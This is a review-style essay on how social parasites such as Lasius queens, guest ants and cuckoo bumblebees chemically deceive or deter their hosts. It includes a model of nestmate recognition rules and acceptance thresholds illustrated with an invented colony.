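The ants *Lasius orientalis* and *L. umbratus* are temporary social parasites, so a newly mated queen must take over another species' colony and get rid of its queen. Taku Shimada and Yuji Tanaka, who keep ants at home, watched such takeovers in captive colonies and described them with the ecologist Keizo Takasuka in *Current Biology* in November 2025.

The intruder first takes on the host's odour, a case of acquired mimicry. Takasuka explains in Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025) that workers would attack a queen who entered directly. Shimada therefore left a *L. orientalis* queen overnight with a few *L. flavus* workers and cocoons so that she would pick up their odour. How she gets it in the wild is unknown. Tomma's *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their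 mother* (2025) describes how the *L. umbratus* queen seized a host worker in her jaws and rubbed it over her body.

The next day Shimada put the *L. orientalis* queen near the entrance of an *L. flavus* colony. She walked in, and some workers fed her. Hours later she found the resident queen, approached slowly and sprayed her with abdominal fluid. The workers became agitated and began to attack their own queen, more violently after each further spray.

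| Intruder | Host | Sprays | Time until the host queen died |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L. orientalis* | *L. flavus* | about 15 in 20 hours | four days |
| *L. umbratus* | *L. japonicus* | 2 | half a day |

Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* gives 16 sprays for *L. orientalis*, perhaps because it counts the first one separately. The figures come from one queen of each species, so the difference in speed may not be typical. The *L. orientalis* queen began laying about ten days after the killing. A year later the colony had some 3,000 workers, all of them her offspring.

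The researchers have not identified the fluid but suspect formic acid, which ants of this subfamily produce and use in defence. Takasuka calls this a "parsimonious hypothesis" in Refractor's *Meet the parasitic invader that tricks ants into killing their own queen*. Tests with synthetic formic acid could show whether it alone is enough to make workers kill their queen.

They would also help to show how the fluid works. It may cover the queen's own odour, so that workers take her for a stranger, or it may act as an alarm signal that marks her as a threat even though workers still recognise her smell. If it only covers her odour, a harmless, strong-smelling substance should have the same effect. If it is an alarm signal, workers should also attack a glass bead treated with it. Takasuka favours the second explanation and thinks the fluid directs aggression at the queen rather than raising it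 in general. The intruder's survival fits this, since workers might have attacked her too if they had become more aggressive in general.

In the cases described so far, a parasite's chemistry mainly affects how hosts classify the parasite or its young. The *Lasius* spray changes how workers classify their own queen. She presumably still carries hydrocarbons they know, but these no longer protect her. An Amazon ant queen also leaves her Dufour's gland secretion on her victim, though she does the killing herself.

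Parasitism evolved separately in the lineages of *L. orientalis* and *L. umbratus*, so the spraying probably did too. Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026) mentions *L. reginae*, which belongs to the same parasitic group as *L. umbratus* but throttles the host queen instead of spraying her. Getting the workers to kill her may be safer for the intruder.

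Ant workers sometimes kill their queen when no parasite is present. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, describe workers that drove out or killed their queens shortly after hibernation. Their colonies lost workers and brood, but the workers eventually gained by producing many sons. The *Lasius* workers seem to gain nothing, since they spend the rest of their lives raising the young of another species. Manipulation by the parasite is therefore a better explanation for their queen killing than conflict within the colony.

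### Alarm as a weapon

Some slave-making ants use a comparable method against nest defenders. *Formica subintegra* and *F. pergandei*, two North American species of the *F. sanguinea* group, have a greatly enlarged Dufour's gland. Regnier and Wilson (1971), in *Chemical communication and 'propaganda' in slave-maker ants*, found that the gland contains large quantities of decyl, dodecyl and tetradecyl acetate, which the raiders discharge at defending workers.

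The acetates act as a long-lasting alarm signal. They attract the slave-makers but make the defenders panic and scatter, leaving the brood exposed. Regnier and Wilson called them "propaganda" substances because they confuse the defenders. Lenoir and colleagues note that biologists now class such a substance as an allomone, a chemical that benefits the species releasing it by changing another species' behaviour. A raider that uses the acetates has less need to smell like its hosts, although the acetates do not conceal it.

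The European *F. sanguinea* has a similar mixture, which resembles secretions of the *Formica* species it enslaves. No one had tested the mixture's effect on those species when Lenoir and colleagues wrote their review, and the resemblance alone can't show that it works as a weapon.

Similar secretions can have different effects. The thief ant *Diplorhoptrum fugax* releases a repellent from its poison gland that makes nurses abandon their brood. Franks, Allies and Bourke (1986), in *Propaganda substances in the cuckoo ant Leptothorax kutteri*, studied a workerless parasite whose queen uses a secretion that makes hostile *L. acervorum* workers from the same colony attack each other. This may be because the secretion sticks to workers that touch her and marks them as enemies, much as the spray seems to mark the *Lasius* queen. Dabbing it on a single worker and watching which ants the others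 attack would test this.

Resistance to such signals may be hard to evolve. Queens of *Bothriomyrmex syrius*, for example, carry a ketone that their host, *Tapinoma simrothi*, uses as an alarm pheromone. *Tapinoma* workers that ignored it would be less vulnerable to the parasite but also less responsive to real alarms from nestmates. The signal can therefore remain effective even if hosts become very good at detecting false nestmates.

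### Guest ants that display their venom

*Megalomyrmex symmetochus* lives in Panama in the nests of *Sericomyrmex amabilis*, an ant that grows fungus for food and has no sting. A guest queen moves in while the host colony is young, and the two colonies grow together. The guests don't help tend the fungus garden. They eat the fungus and the hosts' larvae but leave the host queen alive.

In *Host colony integration* (2018), Neupert, DeMilto and colleagues analysed the guest ants' hydrocarbons and staged encounters between guests and hosts. *Why freeloader baby-eating ants are welcomed to the colony* (Ohio State University, 2018) describes the guests' hydrocarbon profiles as subdued, but neither mimicry nor insignificance seemed to explain why the hosts accept the guests. A host worker would lunge at a guest, then pull back and bow its head instead of biting. The guests' venom contains volatile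 alkaloids, which hosts can detect from a distance.

In *Guest-ant social parasites avoid conflict with social hosts using venom signaling*, Boot, Sozanski and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 51 of the videos to find out how venom affects these conflicts. In each trial, five host workers from a colony without guests spent 15 minutes in a small dish with a piece of their fungus garden. The researchers then added one guest from elsewhere. They scored only the first encounter, so that earlier fights or venom could not influence the result.

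The hosts were usually the aggressors. They made 89 direct attacks, such as bites and lunges, while the guests stung 25 times. Host workers bit the guest in 28 of the 51 encounters, and whenever both biting and stinging occurred, the bite came first. Workers that have never lived with guests can therefore recognise one as an intruder despite its subdued chemical profile.

The guests used their venom mostly without contact. They raised the abdomen, or raised it and flexed it rhythmically ("flagging"), 92 times in total, and both movements can release venom into the air. Raising the abdomen was common early in an encounter and was the only venom-related behaviour that guests used much when no host bit them. After a bite they were more likely to flag or sting, and the odds of a more escalated response rose about 32-fold (uncertainty range roughly 6 to 189).

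Hosts backed away, turned aside or tucked in their antennae more often in encounters where the guest raised its abdomen or stung them with its abdomen tucked beneath its body. Flagging and sideways stings had no significant effect. Boot and colleagues suggest that guests flag only when the hosts are already committed to attacking. Guests broke off 25 of the 34 encounters that one side clearly ended, so venom may give them a chance to escape even when the hosts don't submit.

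A guest has good reason to save its venom. The researchers estimated that it stores about nine droplets, each containing 4.6 micrograms of the active alkaloid. A dose of 11.7 micrograms, which takes three droplets to deliver, has a 90 per cent chance of killing a host. One guest could kill about three hosts, but they would take hours to die and could keep fighting until then. Hosts outnumber guests in the nest by at least two to one.

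Boot and colleagues interpret the display as an honest signal, which gives hosts reliable information about the danger of attacking. Guests usually raised their abdomens before hosts first submitted, which supports this interpretation. But the researchers generally couldn't see the venom and inferred its use from the guests' posture, so the hosts may have responded to the movement itself. Long or intense encounters could also involve more venom use and more submission without one causing the other. To show that the signal is honest, researchers would need to test whether the display reflects how much venom a guest has or how ready it is to sting.

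### Why keep a guest that eats the brood?

The guests can protect the colony against a worse enemy, *Gnamptogenys hartmani*, a third ant species that raids *Sericomyrmex* and destroys its fungus gardens. Adams, Liberti and colleagues (2013), in *Chemically armed mercenary ants protect fungus-farming societies*, found that the guests defend the host colony with their venom. The guests' odour alone discouraged raider scouts from recruiting nestmates, which may prevent some raids. According to Mental Floss, the venom also seems to disrupt recognition among the raiders, which then kill each other.

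Let *C* be the harm that guests do to a colony, *p* the chance of a raid, *B* the losses the guests would prevent in a raid, and *E* the losses the colony would suffer in driving them out. The colony does better to keep the guests than to evict them if *C* is smaller than *pB* + *E*. If *C* is smaller than *pB* alone, the colony is also better off than if the guests had never arrived. If *C* falls between *pB* and *pB* + *E*, the guests do more harm than good, but evicting them would do the colony even more harm.

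Because the guests can sting, a host colony that resists them may lose workers, while one that submits loses mainly food and brood. Boot and colleagues compare this to a mafia-like strategy, in which a parasite retaliates against hosts that resist. But the guests also have reason to limit the harm they do, because they depend on one host colony and killing its workers would reduce their own food supply.

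The size of *C* is uncertain. Rachelle Adams, who led the guest-ant research, says that the hosts grow more fungus than they need and that their colonies remain healthy. But National Geographic's *Mercenary ants protect farmers with chemical weapons* reports that guests clip the wings of young host queens, which then stay and work in the garden instead of founding colonies. A large, healthy colony can still have low fitness if few of its queens leave. The guests live in about three-quarters of host colonies by one estimate and more than 80 per cent by another, but this doesn't show that *C* is small, because a harmful parasite that is hard to remove could be just as common.

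Hosts that live with guests may also tolerate them for reasons unrelated to these benefits. *Host colony integration* reports a lack of aggression in workers from parasitised colonies. These workers emerge in a nest that already contains guests and could learn the guests' odour, as the slaves of *Polyergus* ants apparently do. They may also have learned to avoid the venom. Swapping host pupae between colonies with and without guests would show how much of the tolerance comes from early experience.

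### Bumblebee males that repel their nurses

The cuckoo bumblebee *Bombus vestalis* has no workers. A female enters a colony of *B. terrestris*, kills its queen and has the workers raise her offspring. Her daughters have a sting and share her adaptations to parasitism, but her sons don't. The sons also make strongly scented secretions in their heads, which they later use to attract mates. In *Born in an Alien Nest*, Lhomme, Ayasse and colleagues (2012) found that males in their first days of adult life already have nearly all the compounds present in the secretions of week-old males. A young male therefore carries a conspicuous foreign odour while he still lives among the hosts.

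The researchers tested whether this odour protects him. They soaked the heads of males in solvent and put a sixteenth of one head's extract on a glass ball 2 centimetres across. The males belonged to *B. vestalis*, its host species or *B. pascuorum*, a non-parasitic bumblebee. Control balls carried only solvent or nothing. Each ball spent five minutes in a host colony, and the observer scored the videos without knowing the treatment.

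In four colonies without parasites, workers attacked the balls with the parasite's odour less often than any others and backed away from them more often (p < 0.001 for every comparison). The odour of their own species' males also reduced attacks compared with plain glass but did not make workers retreat, so the parasite's odour did not simply pass as familiar. Workers attacked balls with the odour of *B. pascuorum* about as often as plain glass, so they were not responding to the parasite's odour just because it was foreign.

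The chemistry is also evidence against mimicry. The males' secretions shared only 10 compounds with those of host males, fewer than with those of *B. pascuorum*. Lhomme and colleagues suggest tetradecyl acetate as a possible repellent because, of the three species, only *B. vestalis* had it, but they did not test it separately on bumblebees. It is also one of the acetates that *Formica subintegra* sprays at defenders.

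The experiment shows that the contents of a male's head can repel workers, but not that a living male releases enough to protect himself. Soaking a whole head in solvent may extract compounds that a young male keeps inside his glands. A more direct test would be to seal the gland openings of some young males and compare attacks on them with attacks on unsealed young males.

Workers in parasitised colonies were less aggressive to the balls in general. This might be because they had learned a mixture of two species' odours or because the parasite female had killed the most aggressive workers. The absence of host queens could also have contributed, since the researchers had removed them only from the parasitised colonies.

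In colonies where *B. vestalis* males had already emerged, workers backed away less often, perhaps because they had become used to the odour, but they did not become more aggressive. A repellent may therefore matter most to the first males that emerge, while later males benefit from the workers' familiarity with their odour.

### Telling deception from deterrence

Hosts that don't attack a parasite may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and held back, and their other behaviour is better evidence of which. Workers that mistake an intruder for a nestmate should groom or feed it, as some *L. flavus* workers fed the disguised queen. Deterred workers should inspect or threaten it and then withdraw. The effect of dose should also differ, because a repellent should usually work better at higher concentrations, whereas too much of a recognition cue can make a mimic less convincing.

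Researchers could test directly whether venom protects the guest ants from attack. Boot and colleagues used a fine glass tube to draw single droplets of venom from anaesthetised guests. Researchers could repeat this until the venom was nearly exhausted, and anaesthetise a second group without taking any. Both groups would have the same hydrocarbons and could make the same movements. If hosts bit the drained guests more often and submitted to them less, the venom would be deterring attacks. If hosts treated both groups alike, the guests' posture or something else about them would be responsible. Researchers could then add a foreign colony's hydrocarbons to guests with full venom sacs to test whether the guests' subdued hydrocarbon profile also helps protect them.

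Neither result would show whether the colony gains from tolerance, since a deceived colony might still benefit from a parasite that drives away raiders, while a deterred one might lose heavily. To measure the gain, researchers would have to remove guests from some colonies, disturb others in the same way without removing any, and count the winged queens and males that each colony produces. They would have to do this in places with and without *Gnamptogenys*. If guests provide a net benefit through defence, colonies that keep them should do better where raids are common but not where raiders are absent. If hosts tolerate guests only because evicting them would do more harm than keeping them, colonies whose guests the researchers removed should do better in both places.

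## Which rule of detection each disguise defeats

Chemical insignificance can work if workers attack individuals with foreign or excessive cues (the undesirable-present rule), but not if they attack individuals that lack expected cues (the desirable-absent rule).

### Added and missing compounds

In *Ants recognize foes and not friends*, Guerrieri, Nehring and colleagues (2009) tested the two rules in the carpenter ant *Camponotus herculeanus* by mixing synthetic hydrocarbons into some workers' liquid food, so that these workers carried a compound their nestmates lacked. Untreated workers were aggressive towards nestmates that carried the compound, but treated workers tolerated nestmates without it. Guerrieri and colleagues concluded that these ants reject individuals with cues that are new to the colony's profile, rather than specifically recognising nestmates.

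Not every new compound had this effect. The researchers tried a linear alkane, an alkane with one methyl branch and an alkane with two, and only the last provoked attacks. *The scent of supercolonies* describes a similar limit in the Argentine ant, whose supercolonies are huge networks of mutually peaceful nests. Researchers mixed synthetic methyl-branched alkanes with extract from an ant's own colony and put the mixture on live workers, which could make normally peaceful colony-mates attack them. A linear alkane of 36 carbons did not provoke attacks, even though Argentine ants do not naturally carry it. The undesirable-present rule must therefore apply only to the kinds of compound that workers use for recognition. This favours parasites with many linear alkanes, such as the slave-making *Temnothorax* ants.

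The result for missing compounds is less secure than the result for added ones. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* points out that the treated carpenter ants stayed together before the tests and could get used to their new odour. They had also known the original odour for much longer. Their templates may have covered both odours, in which case an untreated nestmate would still have matched. A stronger test would raise workers from emergence in a colony that always carries the added compound, then introduce ants without it.

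### Ants that cannot smell

The two rules predict opposite behavior in a worker that has lost its sense of smell. It should attack nobody if workers attack only when they detect something foreign, but everybody, including its nestmates, if workers must detect familiar cues before they hold back.

In *Odor coding of nestmate recognition in the eusocial ant Camponotus floridanus*, Ferguson, Park and colleagues (2020) tested this with two drugs, one that blocks a protein called Orco and one that activates it. All of an insect's odorant receptors depend on Orco as a partner, so each drug affects all of them at once. The researchers put two workers in a box and blew drug vapour over them for three minutes.

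Workers given either drug almost stopped fighting ants from other colonies (p = 0.04 for the blocker and 0.003 for the activator, with 10 to 12 pairs in each group) and did not become more aggressive to nestmates. Drugged workers still bit or opened their jaws about as readily as untreated ones when a clean filament brushed their heads, so the drugs had not simply made them placid.

The undesirable-present rule predicts the result with the blocker. The result with the activator is harder to explain, because a worker whose receptors respond abnormally should smell something unlike its template and attack its nestmates. Ferguson and colleagues propose that a worker attacks only when it detects a precise foreign signature and otherwise accepts the other ant. Since workers meet nestmates far more often than strangers, accepting an ant when in doubt would usually be right.

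Another test uses an odourless object, which leaves the worker able to smell normally. In *Friends and Foes from an Ant Brain's Point of View*, Brandstaetter, Rössler and Kleineidam (2011) presented tethered workers with heated dummies that carried their own colony's odour, the odour of one of two other colonies, or no colony odour. Workers threatened dummies carrying a foreign odour more often than dummies carrying their own colony's odour, which they threatened in only one of 20 trials. Their response to dummies without colony odour did not differ significantly from their response to nestmate odour (p = 0.37), though a test this small could have missed a modest difference.

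Both experiments are evidence that a complete lack of odour does not provoke attack, but they are weaker evidence about an odour with a part missing. A worker that smells nothing may not register that it has met an ant, and so may never compare the odour with its template. *Comparative transcriptomics and phylostratigraphy of Argentine ant odorant receptors* notes that research on receptors and behaviour has typically disabled the whole system rather than single receptors. Blocking the receptor for one expected compound would be a better test of the desirable-absent rule.

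Ferguson and colleagues allow that workers may also react when critical components are missing. They cite *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants* (2018), in which Neupert, Hornung and colleagues divided a *C. floridanus* colony into groups and added one or two hydrocarbons to the groups' odours to test whether workers learn only what all nestmates have in common or learn several profiles separately. Ants with several templates could require different compounds in each.

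The ants' sensory system could explain why they respond more strongly to added compounds than to missing ones. Nehring and colleagues describe two possibilities in their study of cockroaches in ant nests. Constant exposure to the colony's compounds may desensitise the neurons that detect them, so that the neurons respond to an increase but not to a reduction. Alternatively, the ants may habituate, meaning that they learn to stop responding to a familiar stimulus. Early recordings from *Camponotus japonicus* supported the first idea, since sensory hairs on the antennae responded to strangers' hydrocarbons but not to those of nestmates. Later recordings from *C. floridanus* showed that its workers do detect nestmate odour, so they have the information needed to notice that part of it is missing, whether or not they act on it.

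### How faint is faint enough?

Under the undesirable-present rule, an intruder that has an odour can still pass if its foreign cues are too faint to provoke its hosts. *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* collects the few relevant measurements. Foundresses of the paper wasp *Polistes dominula* ignored lures carrying a third of one wasp's surface extract but attacked lures carrying two-thirds. Workers of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* can detect one ten-thousandth of a worker's extract. *Camponotus aethiops* workers can distinguish between concentrations of a single hydrocarbon, including one as low as 0.3 times the amount on an ant.

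Lorenzi and d'Ettorre suggest on this basis that wasps may have a higher detection threshold than ants. The figures differ more than three-thousandfold, but the wasps' threshold is the amount that provokes aggression, while the figure for *A. senilis* is the amount a worker can detect. A wasp may well smell a third of an extract without becoming aggressive.

Carrying less odour seems to work differently for parasites of wasps and parasites of ants. *Polistes atrimandibularis* females arrive with about a fifth of their host's hydrocarbon, which is below the amount that provoked *P. dominula*. In an *A. senilis* nest, an intruder with a fifth of a worker's hydrocarbon would carry 2,000 times the smallest amount the ants can detect. An ant parasite could hardly go unnoticed unless it carried almost none. It might still benefit from a weaker odour, since both wasps and ants are more aggressive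 towards lures with more extract on them.

A threshold measured with a lure doesn't reliably predict how wasps will respond to a live parasite. *P. biglumis* foundresses attack *P. atrimandibularis* even though the parasite carries little hydrocarbon. They may have a lower threshold than *P. dominula*, or they may react more strongly to the parasite's alkenes than a wasp does to the odour of its own species.

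### Ants that lost their alkenes

Recent experiments with ozone seem to contradict the idea that missing compounds don't matter. Ozone attacks the double bonds in alkenes but hardly affects alkanes. Jiang, Bhat and colleagues used it to alter workers' profiles, then returned the workers to their nestmates (*Oxidizing pollutants can disrupt nestmate recognition in ants*, 2026).

The first experiment used the harvester ant *Messor barbarus*. Four workers from one colony lived together for four days. The researchers then took one out, exposed it to ozone or ordinary air for two hours, and filmed its return for ten minutes. Nestmates threatened and bit workers that had been exposed to 100 parts per billion of ozone or more. With data from all colonies combined, the effect was already significant at 50 parts per billion. Ozone commonly reaches 30 parts per billion in cities and often exceeds 100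 in highly polluted regions.

Chemical analysis confirmed that the treated ants had less alkene and about as much alkane as before. The same happened in five other species at 100 parts per billion. Nestmates became aggressive toward treated ants in all of the six species except the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*. Aggression between colonies of that ant is low anyway, so its tolerance is weak evidence of how it would respond to an incomplete profile.

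The simplest interpretation is that workers noticed that the alkenes were missing and applied the desirable-absent rule. But ozone also breaks alkenes at the double bond into fragments that contain oxygen, and any that remained on the cuticle could be foreign cues. In that case, nestmates would be following the undesirable-present rule. Losing alkenes also raises the alkanes' share of the profile, which workers might perceive as an excess. This last explanation is weak for *M. barbarus*, whose profile contains so little alkene that losing it barely changes the other shares. Jiang and colleagues note that ozone may have affected the ants in other ways, such as by changing their behaviour.

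Nestmates treated the exposed ants less harshly than they treated strangers, which fits both rules. A stranger of the same species has a whole profile in the wrong proportions, while an exposed ant has lost or gained only a little. To separate the rules, researchers could put synthetic alkenes back on exposed workers. If that stopped the attacks, the missing alkenes had caused them. Otherwise, the ants were probably reacting to fragments or to behaviour, which researchers could check by putting only the fragments on untreated workers.

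If the test showed that the missing alkenes were responsible, researchers would have to explain why ants attack a nestmate without alkenes but ignore a dummy without any odour. *Formica japonica* workers also ignored dummies coated with only the alkanes from a colony's blend. Perhaps a worker applies the desirable-absent rule only after it has smelled enough to recognise an ant or a nestmate. The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* fits this idea, since most isolated silverfish had some host odour left and workers attacked them more. Researchers could test the idea by reducing the nestmate odour on a dummy in steps. Aggression should rise as the odour becomes incomplete and fall again as the odour disappears, whereas under the undesirable-present rule alone it should never rise.

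For now, the evidence that workers attack individuals with foreign cues is much stronger than the evidence that they attack individuals with missing cues. But most of the direct tests used *Camponotus* ants, and other host species may follow a different rule.

### How strict should a worker be?

A worker that follows either rule still needs an acceptance threshold. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve modeled the best threshold for an animal that must tell members of its own species apart. Biologists have since extended the model to parasites. For example, *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) applies it to birds that must decide whether to throw an egg out of the nest.

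Some strangers resemble the template more closely than some nestmates do. Emery and Tsutsui (2013), in *Recognition in a Social Symbiosis*, call admitting a stranger an acceptance error and rejecting a nestmate a rejection error. When the two groups overlap in this way, a worker can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

A simplified calculation shows what the best threshold depends on. Suppose workers meet *n* nestmates and *s* strangers a day. Rejecting a nestmate costs the colony *R*, and admitting a stranger costs it *A*. At a given threshold, workers accept a share *p* of the nestmates and a share *q* of the strangers. The expected daily loss is then:

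*nR*(1 − *p*) + *sAq*

Raising the threshold increases both *p* and *q*. At first it mostly lets in more nestmates, because strangers usually differ more from the template. The best threshold is the point at which the harm from admitting slightly more strangers equals the benefit of accepting slightly more nestmates. Workers should therefore be stricter where strangers are common or harmful, and more tolerant where strangers are rare or where rejecting a nestmate is a serious loss. *The action component of recognition systems* (2004) reviews examples from many kinds of animals and treats the response as flexible, depending on how harmful errors are and how often an animal meets each kind of individual.

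The result is different for a perfect copy, because copies and nestmates have the same odours and *p* and *q* are therefore equal at every threshold. The loss is *nR* when workers reject everyone, *sA* when they accept everyone, and somewhere between the two at any other threshold. If workers meet 99 nestmates for every copy, rejecting everyone gives the smaller loss only if accepting a copy does more than 99 times as much damage as losing a nestmate. A colony that rejected all its members would cease to exist, so in practice it has to let the copy in.

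Reeve's threshold is how far an individual can differ from the template and still be accepted, but it doesn't determine whether a missing compound counts as a difference. A colony can therefore be strict about foreign cues and still ignore missing ones.

### An invented colony

In this invented example, a colony recognises its members by two compounds, and its template has 50 units of A and 30 of B. Nestmates differ from the template by up to 5 units in either compound, and workers tolerate differences of up to 10. Under the undesirable-present rule, workers reject an individual that exceeds the template by more than 10 units in any compound, counting the template value as zero for compounds it lacks. Under the desirable-absent rule, they reject an individual that falls more than 10 units short in A or B.

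| Individual | Amounts | Undesirable-present, tolerance 10 | Desirable-absent, tolerance 10 | Undesirable-present, tolerance 3 | Desirable-absent, tolerance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the nestmates | A 54, B 27 | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Stranger | A 30, B 55 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Imperfect copy | A 55, B 25, foreign X 4 | accept | accept | reject | reject |
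| Blank intruder | A 10, B 6 | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Callow | A 5, B 3 | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Perfect copy | A 50, B 30 | accept | accept | accept | accept |

The stranger has 25 units too much B and 20 too little A, so it fails both rules. The imperfect copy is at most 5 units off for any compound and passes both. The blank intruder has no excess of any compound, so it passes the undesirable-present rule. It fails the desirable-absent rule because it lacks 40 units of A and 24 of B, but the colony's own callow also fails that rule.

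Cutting the tolerance to 3 catches the imperfect copy but also some nestmates. If every amount within the 5-unit range is equally likely and A and B vary independently, 36 per cent of nestmates fail the undesirable-present rule. If workers apply both rules, 64 per cent fail at least one. The blank intruder would pass the undesirable-present rule even at a tolerance of zero.

The colony can avoid most of this damage by setting a lower tolerance for X, which no nestmate carries. Workers could keep a tolerance of 10 for A and B but use 3 for X, which would catch the copy without rejecting any nestmates. A wholly foreign compound is therefore more dangerous to a parasite than a wrong proportion of a shared one. *Polistes sulcifer* loses its own compound within days of entering a nest, and the slave-making *Temnothorax* ants carry no compound that is wholly foreign to their hosts. The lowest tolerance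 the colony can set for X depends on the smallest amount its workers can smell.

The callow is a harder problem. Workers could apply the desirable-absent rule only to individuals with more than 10 units in total, which would spare the callow with its 8 and catch the blank intruder with its 16. But an intruder with half as much odour would get in again, and workers would attack the callow when it reached 16 units as it matured. They would need other evidence of its age, perhaps its soft cuticle or the way it moves. Older ants of some species can evidently tell callows from old workers, so workers could conceivably demand the colony odour only from mature adults.

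### Copies, blanks and checks in general

The same reasoning applies to any check that has to admit members and keep out deceivers, whether or not it relies on hydrocarbons. An imperfect copy differs measurably from a member, so a stricter threshold can catch it, though it will also turn away more members. A stricter threshold doesn't help against a blank if the detector looks only for signs of an outsider, because a blank has none. A doorman with a list of banned guests will admit a banned person who gives no name, however carefully he reads the list. To keep that person out, he has to ask for a membership card, and then he will also turn away new members whose cards haven't arrived.

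A parasite that matches the colony odour perfectly defeats the host whichever rule the host uses. The host then needs a cue that the parasite hasn't copied, or a colony odour that changes faster than parasites can copy it. The arms race that Nash and colleagues proposed for Danish *Myrmica rubra* would be a slow change of this kind. Such a change would be little use against a parasite that takes its compounds from the hosts, because it would pick up the new odour too. Hosts can also keep checking after they have admitted a parasite, as slaves in acorn ant colonies seem to do when they kill the slave-makers' pupae.

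A parasite can use the two disguises at different times. An Amazon ant queen enters a colony with few chemical cues, so she doesn't need to match the odour of a colony she has never met. She later takes on that odour, which protects her if workers eventually expect nestmates to carry it. Chemical insignificance can prevent rejection, but it can't make a worker pick up and feed a parasite, as *Maculinea* caterpillars require.

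### Where real hosts depart from the model

Real workers don't simply accept or reject an intruder, as workers in the invented colony do. They may inspect, threaten, bite or kill it, and they respond to more than its hydrocarbons. For example, workers attack nearly odourless Amazon ant queens, but these queens also run and bite, so the attacks don't show which rule the workers follow.

The template can also change. *Rapid Decision-Making with Side-Specific Perceptual Discrimination in Ants* reports that restrained *Camponotus aethiops* workers opened their jaws within 120 to 160 milliseconds of meeting a foreign colony's odour, while none of ten workers did so for nestmate odour. Other workers became less aggressive to freshly killed ants from a foreign colony after 18 to 24 hours of exposure to that colony's hydrocarbons on glass, so even a very fast reaction can change within a day.

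*Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile in Acromyrmex echinatior* describes a similar experiment in leaf-cutting ants. Workers exposed for three days to the odour of another species, *A. octospinosus*, threatened it for a median of 0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for workers exposed only to solvent (p < 0.01). Exposure to the odour of another colony of their own species made no significant difference (p = 0.70), even though the researchers tested three times as many ants.

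An intruder that survives its first day might therefore become more acceptable without changing its own odour. But in these experiments the odour came from glass or an extract, and no attack accompanied it. Workers might not get used to the odour of a parasite that is biting them. Researchers could test this by confining a parasite behind mesh in one group of host workers and letting another loose in a second group, then presenting both groups with the parasite's odour on a dummy.

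Some ants seem to use more than one template. In the Amazonian forest of French Guiana, *Camponotus femoratus* and *Crematogaster levior* share nests, apparently to the benefit of both. Emery and Tsutsui found two chemical types of *C. levior*, one with no compounds in common with *C. femoratus* and the other with only two. *C. levior* workers were still less aggressive to *C. femoratus* from their own nest than to those from other nests. Both species also kept attacking strangers of their own species. A single template broad enough to include both odours should have made them worse at recognising those strangers, so they may judge each species by separate cues. A parasite could exploit this if its hosts became familiar with its own odour, and it would then not need to copy theirs or have a blank cuticle.

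Workers in the same colony also differ in how strictly they reject strangers. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* proposes that each worker has its own boundary between nestmates and strangers, which shifts with the individuals it meets. It cites evidence that ants working outside the nest are more aggressive than those inside. An intruder may therefore face the most danger at the entrance, and a parasite that gets in another way, such as a caterpillar carried in an ant's jaws, may avoid the most aggressive workers.

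An intruder's chance of escaping attack also depends on how many workers inspect it. If each worker had an independent 5 per cent chance of attacking, the intruder would get past 20 workers without being attacked only 36 per cent of the time. Nestmates meet one another constantly, so if workers mistakenly attacked them at the same rate, nearly two-thirds of nestmates would be attacked within 20 meetings. Real workers must make far fewer mistakes about nestmates, or stop an attack once further contact reveals the mistake.
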